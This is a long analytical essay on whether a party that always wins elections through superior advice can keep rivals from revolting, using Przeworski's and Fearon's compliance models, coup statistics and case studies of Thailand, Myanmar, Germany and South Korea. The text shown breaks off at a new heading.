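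Case's criticism matters most for the question of dominance without force. If rioters helped to win some of the campaigns in the 53%, a party whose supporters stay strictly peaceful might do worse than that figure suggests. If its supporters rioted to bring it back to power, the party would owe its position partly to force used by a crowd it could not control.

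## Why would rivals keep accepting defeat by an actor that always wins?

After every election, the advised party's rival can go into opposition and try again, or it can ask its allies in the army to overturn the result. Most losing parties in established democracies never seriously consider turning to the army. Political scientists have tried to explain this with models of "self-enforcing" democracy, in which each side obeys the result because it expects to do better that way than by fighting. But these models mostly assume that today's losers may win later, whereas the advised party's rival always loses.

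### Waiting for a turn

The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote in 1991 that democracy is a system in which parties lose elections. As the politics site Good Authority explains, he thought losers accept defeat because the rules are predictable but the results are not, so they can hope to win next time under the same rules. His *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) reduces the argument to a coin toss that decides who governs, with the winner taking the larger share of what there is to divide. Even if neither side cares about democracy, the loser does better by waiting than by rebelling for a possible short-term gain, provided it has a good enough chance of winning a later toss. The winner likewise does better by tossing the coin again than by provoking a rebellion.

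Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a fight gives the victor permanent control but destroys a share α of everything worth controlling. A party with probability q of winning the fight accepts elections only if its probability p of winning them satisfies:

p ≥ (1 − α)q

If the fight would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth and the rival would win it 40% of the time, the rival needs at least a 32% chance of winning at the polls to accept elections instead of fighting. Losers get nothing in this version, so a party that can never win an election will fight if it has any chance of victory, unless fighting would destroy everything.

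Real losers usually get something, such as seats, salaries and some public spending in their home regions. Suppose office is worth 100 a term and opposition 20, and the loser looks two terms ahead. A revolt costs 20 whatever happens and succeeds with probability 0.4. Success brings office for both terms, worth 200, and failure brings nothing. The revolt is therefore worth 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60. If the loser complies, it gets 20 now and has a probability p of winning the next election, so complying is worth:

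20 + 100p + 20(1 − p) = 40 + 80p

Complying is worth 80 to a loser with an even chance of winning the next election, who therefore waits, but only 40 to a loser with no chance, who revolts. Complying and revolting are worth the same when the loser's chance of winning is 25%, so a party that wins more than three elections in four gives its rival a reason to rebel.

Whether a rival keeps accepting defeat depends on the chance it thinks it has of winning later, not its actual chance. In *Professor Przeworski*, a 2026 interview with Selcuk Gultasli, Przeworski called elections a siren song because people keep expecting to win the next one. A rival that always loses by two points may stay hopeful for decades. But a rival that has learned how good the advised party's advisers are may give up after the second defeat, so the party has a reason not to boast about them.

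### Making defeat bearable

The party can keep a hopeless rival from revolting by making opposition more attractive or revolt less likely to succeed.

| Change to the example | Complying with no chance of winning | Revolting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| Opposition is worth 35 a term | 70 | 60 |
| A revolt succeeds with probability 0.25 | 40 | 30 |

The dominant party can make opposition more valuable by sharing its gains, for instance by giving the rival committee chairs or a say over the budget. Anything above 30 a term is enough to prevent a revolt. If the extra 10 comes out of the party's own 100, the party keeps 180 over two terms. If it shared nothing and the rival revolted, it could expect only 0.6 × 200 = 120, before subtracting the damage from the revolt. The party could instead lose the next election on purpose with a probability of one in four. This would also reduce its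 expected total by 20, but the party would no longer always win.

If the party refuses to share, it needs the other remedy, a force that can defeat a revolt, such as loyal units of the state's army or a crowd large enough to make soldiers hesitate.

Sharing seems to take less from the party, but the rival has to believe that it will continue. After the first term, a successful revolt would bring only one term in office, so attempting one is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. The party can then cut the value of opposition from 35 to 20 without making a revolt worthwhile. A rival that foresees this expects 35 + 20 = 55 from complying, which is less than the 60 it expects from revolting immediately, so it revolts. The party can prevent this by giving the rival slightly more than 40 in the first term. Otherwise it needs some way to make its promise to keep sharing believable.

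### Who would make the winner keep its word?

Citizens might enforce limits on their ruler. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated this as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, as Fearon describes it, two groups watch a ruler who may violate the rights of either. Resistance involves some loss and works only if both groups join in. A ruler who robs one group may offer the other a share, but a group that accepts cannot expect help if the ruler later robs it. Both groups may therefore resist any violation, even one that benefits them. But if each expects the other not to resist, neither will.

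The rival's share would be safe if the advised party's own voters turned against the party for taking it away. Voters in an ordinary democracy have a selfish reason to do this, because their party may be in opposition after the next election, but that reason is much weaker after ten straight victories.

Fearon extended the idea to a large population. In his model, a ruler collects a fixed amount each period, hands out some of it and keeps the rest, and citizens can remove the ruler if enough of them protest. Suppose the ruler collects 100 and values each period at 90% of the one before. Citizens can then get at most 90 per period, because keeping 10 every period is worth the same to the ruler as taking 100 once and losing office. But citizens can secure this share only if they can see what the ruler is doing. If a citizen who receives nothing may not know whether anyone else has been cheated,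 and very small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can keep everything without facing a revolt.

Everybody knows when the next election is due, so if the ruler cancels it, all citizens learn at the same moment that the ruler has broken the rules. The vote count combines what millions of people know separately about how the government has treated them. Elections also make some revolts unnecessary. Citizens can't tell bad luck from theft, so without elections they have to revolt in every bad year to keep the ruler honest, even if one year in five is bad through luck alone. With elections they can vote the ruler out instead, and the ruler leaves because a revolt would otherwise follow.

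Fearon thought Przeworski had not explained why anyone would use elections. If their purpose is to give each side a turn, tossing a coin would work better, because the parties could weight it to match their strength in a fight. Parties that dislike risk would prefer a fixed division of the spoils. Przeworski answered in 1999 that no agreement can cover every decision a ruler might face, and that a permanent ruler would use the decisions it left out to weaken everyone else. If he is right, the rival has good reason to distrust any deal with a party that never leaves office.

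In Fearon's model, the party has some protection against a coup. If the rival seizes power a week after a fair election, it openly breaks a rule, and people who might resist know that everyone else saw it too. The rival has less protection from the party, because a government can cheat in small steps. It may buy one newspaper, ban one candidate or add a few votes in some districts, without any step being blatant enough to bring people onto the streets. Fearon called this the potential Achilles' heel of elections. A party with superb advice would probably be very good at cheating this way, and after ten defeats its rival could hardly tell whether the elections had been honest or slightly rigged.

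Independent observers can make cheating easier to see. Fearon cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which monitors were assigned to polling stations close to randomly and the incumbent did almost 6% worse at the stations they visited. If the advised party wins honestly, it has good reason to invite observers.

In many countries citizens are too weak to punish anyone, yet armed elites still hand over power after elections. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) offers an explanation. When a leader refuses to step down, the rightful winner can threaten a coup. But a coup is dangerous, and if the leader offers to forget the matter and resume elections, the winner would rather accept, so the threat is empty. Voters make it believable without taking any action. They think less of a leader who has defied them, so the two sides can't simply return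 to their old electoral odds. This explains why a leader who has lost might leave, but a rival that never wins doesn't benefit from the threat.

### Keeping hold of the money

A rival with support in the army may want something safer than a promise. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, model an old elite, such as a military government, that must decide whether to allow elections it expects to lose. If it hands over the whole state, the new government will offer it only as much as it could expect to gain from a coup. Retaking power is at least slightly harder than keeping it, so the elite would end up worse off and refuses to allow the elections, even if it would lose very little of its strength.

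A constitution that gives the elite a veto doesn't solve this problem, because the new government can declare it illegitimate. The threat of a coup doesn't solve it either, because the government offers only just enough to make a coup not worth trying.

For example, suppose state revenue is worth 1 a year and both sides value each year at 90% of the one before, so that all present and future revenue is worth 10. If a military government faces a 5% risk of overthrow each year, staying in power is worth about 6.6 to it. Suppose also that after a handover, its chance of taking power back would be 5% lower than its chance of keeping it had been. The elected government would then need to offer the generals only about 6.2 to keep them from retaking power. Because that is less than 6.6, the generals don't hand over power in the first place.

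Generals may accept elections if they keep direct control of enough revenue, for example by running mines, companies or ministries themselves. The new government could not take that revenue just by passing a law and would have to risk a violent conflict. Suppose a revolution would destroy a fifth of all revenue, and the military has a 4% chance each year of losing its ability to stage a coup. According to the model, the generals would keep about 92% of the revenue and the elected government would get 8% until the generals lost that ability. Other assumptions would give a different split, but the example shows how little an election winner may control.

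The elite must also stay strong enough to defend what it keeps. With the same numbers, it would refuse to hold elections if leaving office cut its chance of a successful coup by more than about 8%, or if its yearly risk of losing the ability to stage a coup were above about 6%.

Outgoing rulers often try to set the terms. Fearon and Francois cite a count by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo in which the old regime wrote the constitution in 39 of 80 transitions to democracy since 1945. The count does not show how many of these regimes also kept control of revenue, which is what matters in the model.

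In the model, an elite that sees clear signs it will soon lose the ability to stage a coup will attempt one immediately, because once that ability is gone it cannot defend its share. A landslide can be such a sign, and Fearon and Francois think it was one in Myanmar before the 2021 coup. The advised party might therefore be safer if it used its advice to win narrowly.

Letting the rival control revenue is more believable than promising it 35 a term, but it makes the party less dominant, because the party does not prevail in the ports and mines if the rival runs them. The rival can also spend the money on soldiers. If the soldiers raise a revolt's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, the revolt is worth 80, and a hopeless rival needs 40 a term rather than 30 to stay peaceful.

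### Fear, mistakes and principles

The two-term example assumes that opposition is only less pleasant than office. A Polish communist reformer once told Przeworski that what mattered was "not whether we would win or lose but what we would lose". If the rival's leaders expect trials and confiscation, a term in opposition might be worth −20 to them, and they would comply only if they had at least an 83% chance of winning next time. Letting defeated politicians keep their freedom and property may protect the advised party more than public spending does.

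The example also assumes that the rival knows its chances in a revolt. If the true probability of success is 0.4 but the rival's friends in the army say it is 0.5, the rival needs a 50% chance of winning the next election to stay peaceful, twice the chance it needed before. The advised party might be able to correct the mistake, but the rival has little reason to believe what that party says about the army.

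The example also leaves out principles. Przeworski, in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, argued that self-interest is enough to explain compliance and that cultural explanations are unlikely. In the 2026 interview he cited research by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik that, as he recalled, found only about 6% of Americans would reject every violation of democratic rules, even to get a policy they wanted. He also cited evidence from Carles Boix that people firmly refuse to give up democracy altogether. The two findings are consistent if people forgive small violations and resist large ones. In the example, a rival that dislikes breaking the law as much as losing 20 would value a revolt at only 40, which is just low enough for it to comply with no hope of winning.

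Voters may also consider the threat of violence. In *Probabilistic Democracy*, Bas and Stone find that voters often re-elect leaders because they fear the conflict that might follow a defeat. Bas and Stone studied incumbents, but the same fear could help an opposition party with allies in the army. Some people who prefer the advised party might vote for its rival to avoid a coup, and the party's advisers would have to win them back.

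### How often do losers get their turn?

In 2014 Przeworski described the results of about 3,000 elections since 1788. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never seen one party peacefully hand power to another after an election. In countries where this did happen, the first handover took nine elections on average, the second only 3.4 more, and the third another 2.3. The risk that elections would break down, through events such as a coup or civil war, also fell as handovers accumulated. It reached zero after more than six handovers, although Przeworski put the threshold anywhere from five to nine, depending on how one counts cases such as France in 1940.

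His explanation is that a party that has lost office and survived is less afraid of losing it again. The advised party's rival would never see that party give up power, so it could not learn from experience that the party would do so. But the figures don't prove that handovers cause stability. Countries where politicians already trust one another may have both more handovers and fewer coups, and few countries have had many handovers, so there is little evidence about the upper end of the range.

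Przeworski's earlier, more directly relevant data show that democracies were more likely to collapse when one party held over two-thirds of legislative seats. They were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. This fits the two-term example, though a party may also hold that large a majority because it has already begun to rig elections.

Income mattered much more. Democracies with an income per person below $1,000 lasted about eight years on average, while none had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices. By 2026 Przeworski knew of one exception, Thailand. In a rich country a revolt puts more wealth at risk, and politicians can live comfortably in opposition, so even a rival with no hope of winning an election may choose to wait rather than revolt.

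Przeworski also told Gultasli that Thailand was the only democracy to have suffered a coup since about 2000. That claim depends on a strict definition of democracy, since soldiers also overthrew elected governments in Mali in 2012 and Niger in 2023. He thinks elected governments that weaken courts, newspapers and other checks on their power are now the greater danger. Some of these governments still lost elections, as in Poland and Hungary, which gives losing parties elsewhere a reason to keep competing.

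A dominant party can win for decades without provoking a revolt. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993. For part of that time its opponents ran Tokyo and other big cities, so they still had some power despite losing national elections.

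## What happened when election winners faced armed rivals?

Soldiers or officials who try to overthrow their own country's leader succeed about half the time. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They included only illegal and open attempts by people inside the state, and counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

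The proportion has hardly changed since. By October 2024 the updated list contained 491 coup attempts, 245 of them successful. In late 2025 soldiers seized power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and tried but failed in Benin. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo note in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) that coup attempts have become much rarer over the decades, while their success rate has stayed fairly stable.

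The advised party can't estimate its own risk from this figure. The 491 attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an average country had about a 4% chance of an attempt in a given year and a 2% chance of a successful one. But the risk varies widely between countries. Thailand had 12 attempts, eight of them successful, while many rich democracies had none. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that a coup in the past five years is associated with a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher. Nearly three quarters of attempts take place in dictatorships, so the 50% success rate mostly reflects attempts against dictators.

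The data also leave out some ways armed men can end an elected government. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, the army chief bluntly advised the prime minister to step down, which Powell and Thyne treat as legal pressure rather than a coup. They also exclude "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes more power. The seven-day test can also mislead. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their coup counts as a failure, but he never recovered his authority and lost his office that December.

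### What officers expect of one another

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined why some coups succeed and others fail. He used data on attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed people who had lived through seven of them in Ghana. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh rejected two common views, that a coup is like a battle won by the stronger side and that it is like an election among officers won by the more popular side. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to join the winners and avoid getting their soldiers killed for a lost cause.

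Singh therefore called a coup a coordination game. Good Authority explains that in such a game, each person has a reason to do whatever he thinks the others will do. The hundred officers with their thresholds were in this position. Singh also explained how plotters exploit it. They seize the main radio station and, instead of explaining their grievances, announce that they have already won and that the whole army is with them. Officers who believe this stop resisting, which makes the announcement true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton (2016) in *Seizing Power*.

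If Singh is right, popularity gives the advised party little direct protection, because its effect depends on whether officers expect other officers to act on public opinion. The reviewer for Good Authority once judged a coup in Lesotho unlikely because an overwhelming majority of its citizens rejected military rule, but later admitted this was a mistake.

Singh also found that coups succeed more often when their leaders have a higher rank. Officers readily believe a general who says the army has changed sides, but they may suspect a captain of bluffing. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, measured a similar difference between "elite officers", such as chiefs of staff and defence ministers drawn from the military, and "combat officers", who had no share in political power. The numbers of successes here are calculated from their percentages.

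| Who led the attempt, 1950–2017 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

So the overall figure of about half combines two very different risks. A coup will probably fail if the rival's allies in the army are discontented captains, but will probably succeed if they are the chief of staff and his deputies. Sutton points out that this difference doesn't prove Singh's theory, since generals may succeed more often simply because they command more troops.

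The Soviet coup of 1991 is better evidence that an actor whose only skill is persuasion could prevail against armed rivals. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses that the coup failed even though the country's top officers backed it. According to Orbach, Singh thought the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had much less force than the plotters but ran a better information campaign. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the attack on parliament.

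Other cases suggest that Singh gave too little weight to loyalty and belief. In February 1936 junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to join them until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down. After that, soldiers who believed the emperor was divine could not support the rebels, even if they expected them to win. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station and announced that they had won, which should have helped them if Singh was right. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan responded by video call on a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. But Erdoğan also had the police and most of the army on his side, so the crowds may not have been decisive.

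### Plotters choose their moment

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that the success rate of coups reflects the behavior of plotters rather than the strength of the governments they attack. Plotters can wait, and they move as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of hanging, so that chance is about the same whether the government is strong or weak.

Baker and colleagues use a formula that makes this easier to see. Let b be what an officer gains from a successful coup and k what he loses if it fails. He joins only if he thinks the probability of success, P, satisfies:

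P ≥ k / (b + k)

An officer who would gain as much from success as he would lose from failure waits until the chance of success is 50%, while one who would lose three times as much as he would gain waits until it is 75%.

Suppose officers in two countries attempt a coup only when they have a 50% chance of success. In the first country, such an opportunity comes every other year on average, so the government has a 25% chance of falling in any year and a 94% chance of falling within ten years. In the second, it comes once every fifty years on average, so the government has a 1% chance of falling in any year and a less than 10% chance of falling within ten years. The success rate therefore matters less to the advised party than how often its rival's friends get a good opportunity.

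By this argument, generals may also succeed more often than captains because they have more to lose and so wait for better odds. Applied to the rates that Albrecht and colleagues found, the formula implies that elite officers would lose about three times as much from failure as they would gain from success, while combat officers would lose less than half as much as they would gain. That is plausible, since a chief of staff has a good position to lose. But all officers may take the same risks, and generals may be better at coups. These rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

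The argument also depends on plotters judging their chances correctly, and some clearly don't. Venezuela had 13 coup attempts, and all of them failed. If each had had an even chance of success, 13 straight failures would happen about once in 8,000 times. Either Venezuelan officers were far too optimistic or failure wasn't so bad for them. Hugo Chávez led one of the failed attempts in 1992, became famous, spent two years in prison and won the presidency in 1998.

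Baker and colleagues try to separate how much people want a coup from how feasible it is. In the simplest version of their model, k is 1 and everyone knows almost exactly how strong the government is. A government of strength 0 falls even if nobody joins the coup, and one stronger than 1 survives even if everybody does. Between these points, the government falls if its strength is at most b / (1 + b), where b is the prize for a successful coup. Raising the prize from 1 to 3 therefore means a coup can topple governments of strength up to 0.75 instead of 0.5. A rival with no hope of winning elections gains more from a coup, as the earlier two-term example showed, and if it shares that gain with its officers, they may attack a government they would otherwise leave alone.

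### Thailand: winning again and again

The cases below were chosen for their contrasts, so they can't show how often election winners survive. The closest match to the advised party is the series of parties associated with Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire who became Thailand's prime minister in 2001. He promised cheap health care and loans for villages, delivered both, and his party won about three quarters of the seats in parliament in 2005. The main opposition party, the Democrats, had last won the most seats in 1992.

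Thaksin had advantages that the advised party lacks, including great wealth and a past career in the police. He also used the state's force in his government's 2003 "war on drugs," in which more than 2,000 people died. But he did not control the army, and many people in Bangkok came to see him as corrupt. After large protests he called an early election in 2006, which the Democrats boycotted and the Constitutional Court annulled.

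That September, while Thaksin was in New York for a United Nations meeting, the army took over without bloodshed. Ulfelder (2010), in *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation*, recounts that a military spokesman apologised to the public for any "inconvenience". According to Ulfelder, the coup surprised researchers because Thailand was fairly rich, its economy had been growing well, it had been a democracy for fifteen years, and power had passed peacefully from one party to another.

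Thaksin had given important commands to old classmates from cadet school, but the army chief had transferred many of Thaksin's supporters over the summer. When the coup came, Thaksin tried to declare a state of emergency on television by telephone, but the broadcast broke off before he finished. The next day the king endorsed the coup leaders. Albrecht and colleagues classify this as an elite officer coup, the kind that usually succeeds.

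A year later, the prime minister was a retired general chosen by the army, and a court had dissolved Thaksin's party and banned 111 of its leaders from politics. His remaining allies regrouped under another name and won the election of December 2007. In 2008, courts removed two of their prime ministers and dissolved the new party. They regrouped again as Pheu Thai, which won an outright majority in 2011, five years after the coup, and Thaksin's sister Yingluck became prime minister.

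In May 2014 the Constitutional Court removed Yingluck, and two weeks later the army chief, Prayut Chan-o-cha, overthrew what remained of her government. This time the generals stayed for five years before holding an election, and they wrote a constitution under which 250 senators they chose helped pick the prime minister. After the first coup, Thaksin's side could still return to power through elections, but the second coup mostly removed that possibility. Pheu Thai won the most seats in 2019, but Prayut remained prime minister.

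Pheu Thai returned to office in 2023 on much worse terms. It came second to Move Forward, a newer party that wanted to reduce the army's role in politics. The senators blocked Move Forward's candidate for prime minister, and Pheu Thai formed a government with parties linked to the men who had overthrown it. The Constitutional Court removed Pheu Thai's first prime minister in 2024. A year later it removed the second, Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn, over a leaked phone call in which she criticised a Thai army commander to Cambodia's former leader. Anutin Charnvirakul, from a rival party, replaced her, and his party came first in the election of February 2026.

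Thaksin and five of his allies served as prime minister between 2001 and 2025, and coups or courts removed all six.

### Myanmar: refusal that soldiers did not join

In Myanmar, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy won more than four fifths of the contested seats in November 2020. The constitution, which an earlier military government had written, gave the army a quarter of all seats and control of the defence, interior and border ministries. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and the president. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, took power.

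Many people did what Sharp recommended. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff walked out, and huge crowds marched. The strikes badly damaged the economy and public services, but the army had income from its own companies and from natural gas, and almost all its units obeyed orders. By the first anniversary, soldiers and police had killed around 1,500 people. Some soldiers and police officers deserted, but they were too few and acted too separately to split the army.

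The election winners then sought military force of their own. Members of the ousted parliament formed a rival government, which declared war on the junta in September 2021 and fought alongside ethnic armies that had resisted the state for decades. These forces took a good deal of territory but not the capital, and many of them were not under the rival government's command.

Min Aung Hlaing was still in charge five years after the coup. Military-controlled courts had sentenced Suu Kyi to 33 years in prison, a term the junta later shortened, and the authorities had dissolved her party. The junta held elections without it in the winter of 2025–26, and the army's allies won. In mid-2026, NewsNow's *Thai Politics News* listed a report on Min Aung Hlaing's first trip abroad since his inauguration.

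### Germany in 1920 and 1932: the same party, two results

In January 1919 the German Social Democrats won 38% of the vote and formed a government with two other parties. Fourteen months later General Walther von Lüttwitz refused an order to disband a naval brigade and sent it into Berlin to install a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The government asked the army's leaders to defend it, but most of them refused to fire on other troops. The ministers fled the city during the night.

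The army had refused to fight for the government, but most of it did not fight for Kapp either. Trade unions called a general strike, and about twelve million people stopped work, which left Berlin without water, electricity or trams. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

The Social Democrats did not enjoy their victory for long. Armed workers who had fought the putsch in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, wanted to go further, and the government sent the army, including some units that had sided with Kapp, against them. In the June election, the party's share of the vote fell to 22%. A year after the putsch, a coalition without the Social Democrats governed Germany. Five years after it, Kapp's old party held cabinet seats, which it had won through elections and bargaining.

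In 1932 the Social Democrats still led the government of Prussia, which contained about three fifths of Germany's people and had tens of thousands of police. They were no longer clear election winners, because their coalition had lost its majority in April, when the Nazis came first. Otto Braun stayed on as premier only because no other majority could agree on a successor. On 20 July the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, dismissed Braun's government under an emergency decree signed by President Paul von Hindenburg. Papen blamed the government for deadly street fighting near Hamburg three days earlier.

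Carl Severing, Prussia's interior minister, said he would yield only to force. That evening a newly appointed police chief came to his office with two officers, and Severing left. The army had taken command in Berlin and detained the city's police leaders for a few hours. The Social Democrats did not call the police or the unions into action. They appealed to a court, which in October restored some of their formal rights but left Papen in control of the police and the ministries. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over these ministries as well. They ruled Prussia both one year and five years after Papen's move.

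Historians disagree about whether resistance to Papen could have worked. More than five million Germans were out of work, so strikers could expect to be replaced, and the Communists despised the Social Democrats. The two attacks also differed legally, because officials who ignored Kapp were obeying the lawful government, while those who ignored Papen would have been disobeying the elected president. This supports Baldwin's view that people respond to the symbols of lawful office, and it shows that an armed rival can acquire those symbols too.

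### South Korea: a vote among soldiers

In April 2024 South Korea's opposition won a large majority in the National Assembly. On the night of 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had won his own election in 2022, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to close the Assembly building. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed from his phone as he went there and climbed over a fence, and he urged the public to come too.

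Lawmakers broke through the blockade, and all 190 members present voted to repeal martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The cabinet lifted martial law before dawn. Special forces had entered the building, but they moved slowly and did not open fire. Their commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order.

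The soldiers could guess what might happen to them if they obeyed an unlawful order, because South Korean courts had convicted Chun Doo-hwan long after his coup of 1979 and 1980 succeeded. The lawmakers' vote then gave every officer the same legal reason to stop, at the same moment, while the country watched. Singh would probably say that the lawmakers had "made a fact" before Yoon could.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee won the early presidential election that June. A year after martial law, the party Yoon had tried to shut out of parliament held both parliament and the presidency. Who will be governing five years after martial law won't be known until December 2029.

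In February 2026 Yoon received a life sentence for rebellion, which he appealed. According to Kim, a seven-year sentence became final in July, partly for using his presidential guards to resist arrest. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reported that on 4 December judges shortened a third sentence from 30 years to 23. Prosecutors in that case had accused him of sending drones over North Korea's capital to create a pretext for martial law. His former defence minister also got 23 years. In the earlier formula, these punishments make k very large for the next president who considers such a plan and for the officers he would need.

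### What separated survival from removal

| Case | Who led the armed side | Did its forces obey? | What the winners did | In office a year later | In office five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | A regional commander | His own did; most of the army stood aside | Fled; unions called a general strike | Coalition without the Social Democrats | Coalition including Kapp's old party |
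| Prussia, 1932 | The German chancellor | Yes | Went to court | Nazis | Nazis |
| Thailand, 2006 | The army chief | Yes | Tried to declare an emergency | The army's appointee | Thaksin's sister |
| Thailand, 2014 | The army chief | Yes | Waited for elections | The coup leader | The coup leader |
| Myanmar, 2021 | The commander-in-chief | Almost entirely | Strikes, then war | The coup leader | The coup leader |
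| South Korea, 2024 | The president | Only in part | Voted to end martial law | The opposition leader | Not yet known |

Popularity does not explain which governments survived. Suu Kyi and Thaksin had won some of the largest majorities in their countries' history, yet coups removed them within hours. The German government of 1920 survived even though voters were about to abandon it.

The behaviour of the armed forces explains much more. Election winners lost office wherever the army acted together under its normal commanders, and kept it where many soldiers waited or held back. This helps to explain why mass refusal to cooperate worked in Germany in 1920 but not in Myanmar. The German strikers faced a small force that had to run a country while the rest of the army watched, whereas Myanmar's army was willing to keep shooting strikers until they gave up.

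Both successful defences also quickly gave people in official roles a clear, lawful reason to refuse. German civil servants could point to a government that still existed, and South Korean officers could point to a vote of parliament. In Thailand the king's endorsement gave officials a reason to go along with the coup, and in Prussia the president's decree gave them a reason to go along with Papen. An adviser who understood this could help the party plan how parliament would meet in an emergency, how it would reach the public if soldiers took the television stations, and which officials would speak first.

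A quick vote would probably not have saved Suu Kyi, because the generals arrested her before parliament could meet and their soldiers expected one another to obey. It is hard to be sure which difference mattered in South Korea, because Yoon had told very few people about his plan. A better-prepared president might have stopped the vote by cutting the electricity and occupying the chamber first.

### Losing office and losing influence

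A leader who loses office can still influence what others do. After 2006 Thaksin held no office and lived abroad for most of the next seventeen years, but millions of voters still supported his side, and his family and money held its parties together. The generals could not take those votes for themselves. They could hold elections and risk losing, as they did in 2007 and 2011, or change the rules so that votes counted for less, as they did after 2014.

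By 2023 Thaksin's side could return to government only by helping its former enemies keep out a more threatening party. The deal took bargaining skill, but Pheu Thai no longer prevailed on most matters that counted, so it wasn't dominant in the sense defined earlier. The deal also disappointed many supporters. When Thaksin left prison, analysts quoted in *Thailand's Thaksin is out of jail, but can he 'leave politics behind'?* (Jones, 2026) thought he was "no longer a political magnet", though they expected him to keep working behind the scenes.

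Thaksin's recent treatment shows how much an unarmed politician can depend on other people's decisions. Xinhua's *Thai appeals court upholds former PM Thaksin's acquittal in royal insult case* (2026) reports that he spent about eight months in prison and received parole in May 2026 and a royal pardon in June. On 2 December, the court upheld his acquittal on a charge that could have sent him back to prison for up to fifteen years. A month earlier, according to Thailandblog's *Pheu Thai ontkent deal over amnestie Thaksin en regeringssteun* (2026), his party had denied trading its support for Prime Minister Anutin for an amnesty for Thaksin. Whether or not there was a deal, a party whose founder needs mercy from the state is in a weak position to bargain with the people who run the state.

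Suu Kyi's party lost more. Many of its supporters kept fighting the junta, but often under commanders she had not chosen and could not reach from prison. The Prussian Social Democrats lost almost everything. The Nazis banned their party in June 1933 and imprisoned or killed many of its members, while Braun escaped to Switzerland. The Social Democrats became a major party again in West Germany after 1945, once foreign armies had destroyed the Nazi government.

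## Have powers without armies of their own lasted?

Election winners who lose the support of the army usually lose office within hours, but some people and institutions have kept their influence for generations with little or no force of their own. Examples include village chiefs in South America, medieval popes, American courts and the state of Costa Rica. All of them had armed people around them, so it matters who those people were and why they mostly left the weaker side alone.

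### Chiefs who could not give orders

In *Society Against the State* (1974), the French anthropologist Pierre Clastres described the chiefs of most Indigenous peoples in lowland South America as leaders who could not make anyone obey. A chief was above all a peacemaker. If two families quarrelled, he tried to calm them by talking, but he could not impose a settlement. If he failed, the quarrel might turn into a feud and he might lose his standing.

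A chief also had to give away almost anything people asked him for, and in some tribes a visitor could pick him out because he owned the least. He had to speak well, and many chiefs gave a loud speech every day praising the ancestors' peaceful ways, while everyone else went about their business and pretended not to hear. In return, the chief was often the only man with several wives.

A war chief could give orders only during a raid, and he lost that authority when the fighters came home. When a Spanish officer wanted Alaykin, a war chief in the Argentine Chaco, to drag his people into a war, Alaykin replied that if he used orders or force on them, "they would turn their backs on me at once."

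Clastres described two men who tried to go further. Fousiwe, a Yanomami war leader, had won prestige through successful raids and wanted another war when his people wanted peace. They refused, so he went to fight without them and was killed by arrows. The Apache leader Geronimo led a victorious attack on the Mexican soldiers who had killed his family, then spent thirty years trying to persuade other Apaches to continue a war they considered finished. He once could recruit only two men for a raid.

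Clastres concluded that a chief who tries to rule always fails. His two examples don't quite show this, because both are chiefs who wanted others to risk their lives in a raid, and refusing to join a raid is easier than resisting a chief who sends armed followers to your house. Clastres also described an exception, the Tupi-Guarani, whose villages could hold several thousand people and whose chiefs had gained real power by the time Europeans arrived. He thought that prophets who led thousands of people away in search of an earthly paradise were reacting against these chiefs, but he inferred this motive from the timing. A teacher at the University of Western Ontario warned students that Clastres wrote as if Amazonian peoples represented all tribal peoples. States did form elsewhere, so some leaders must have gone from persuading people to commanding them.

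### What happens to bossy leaders

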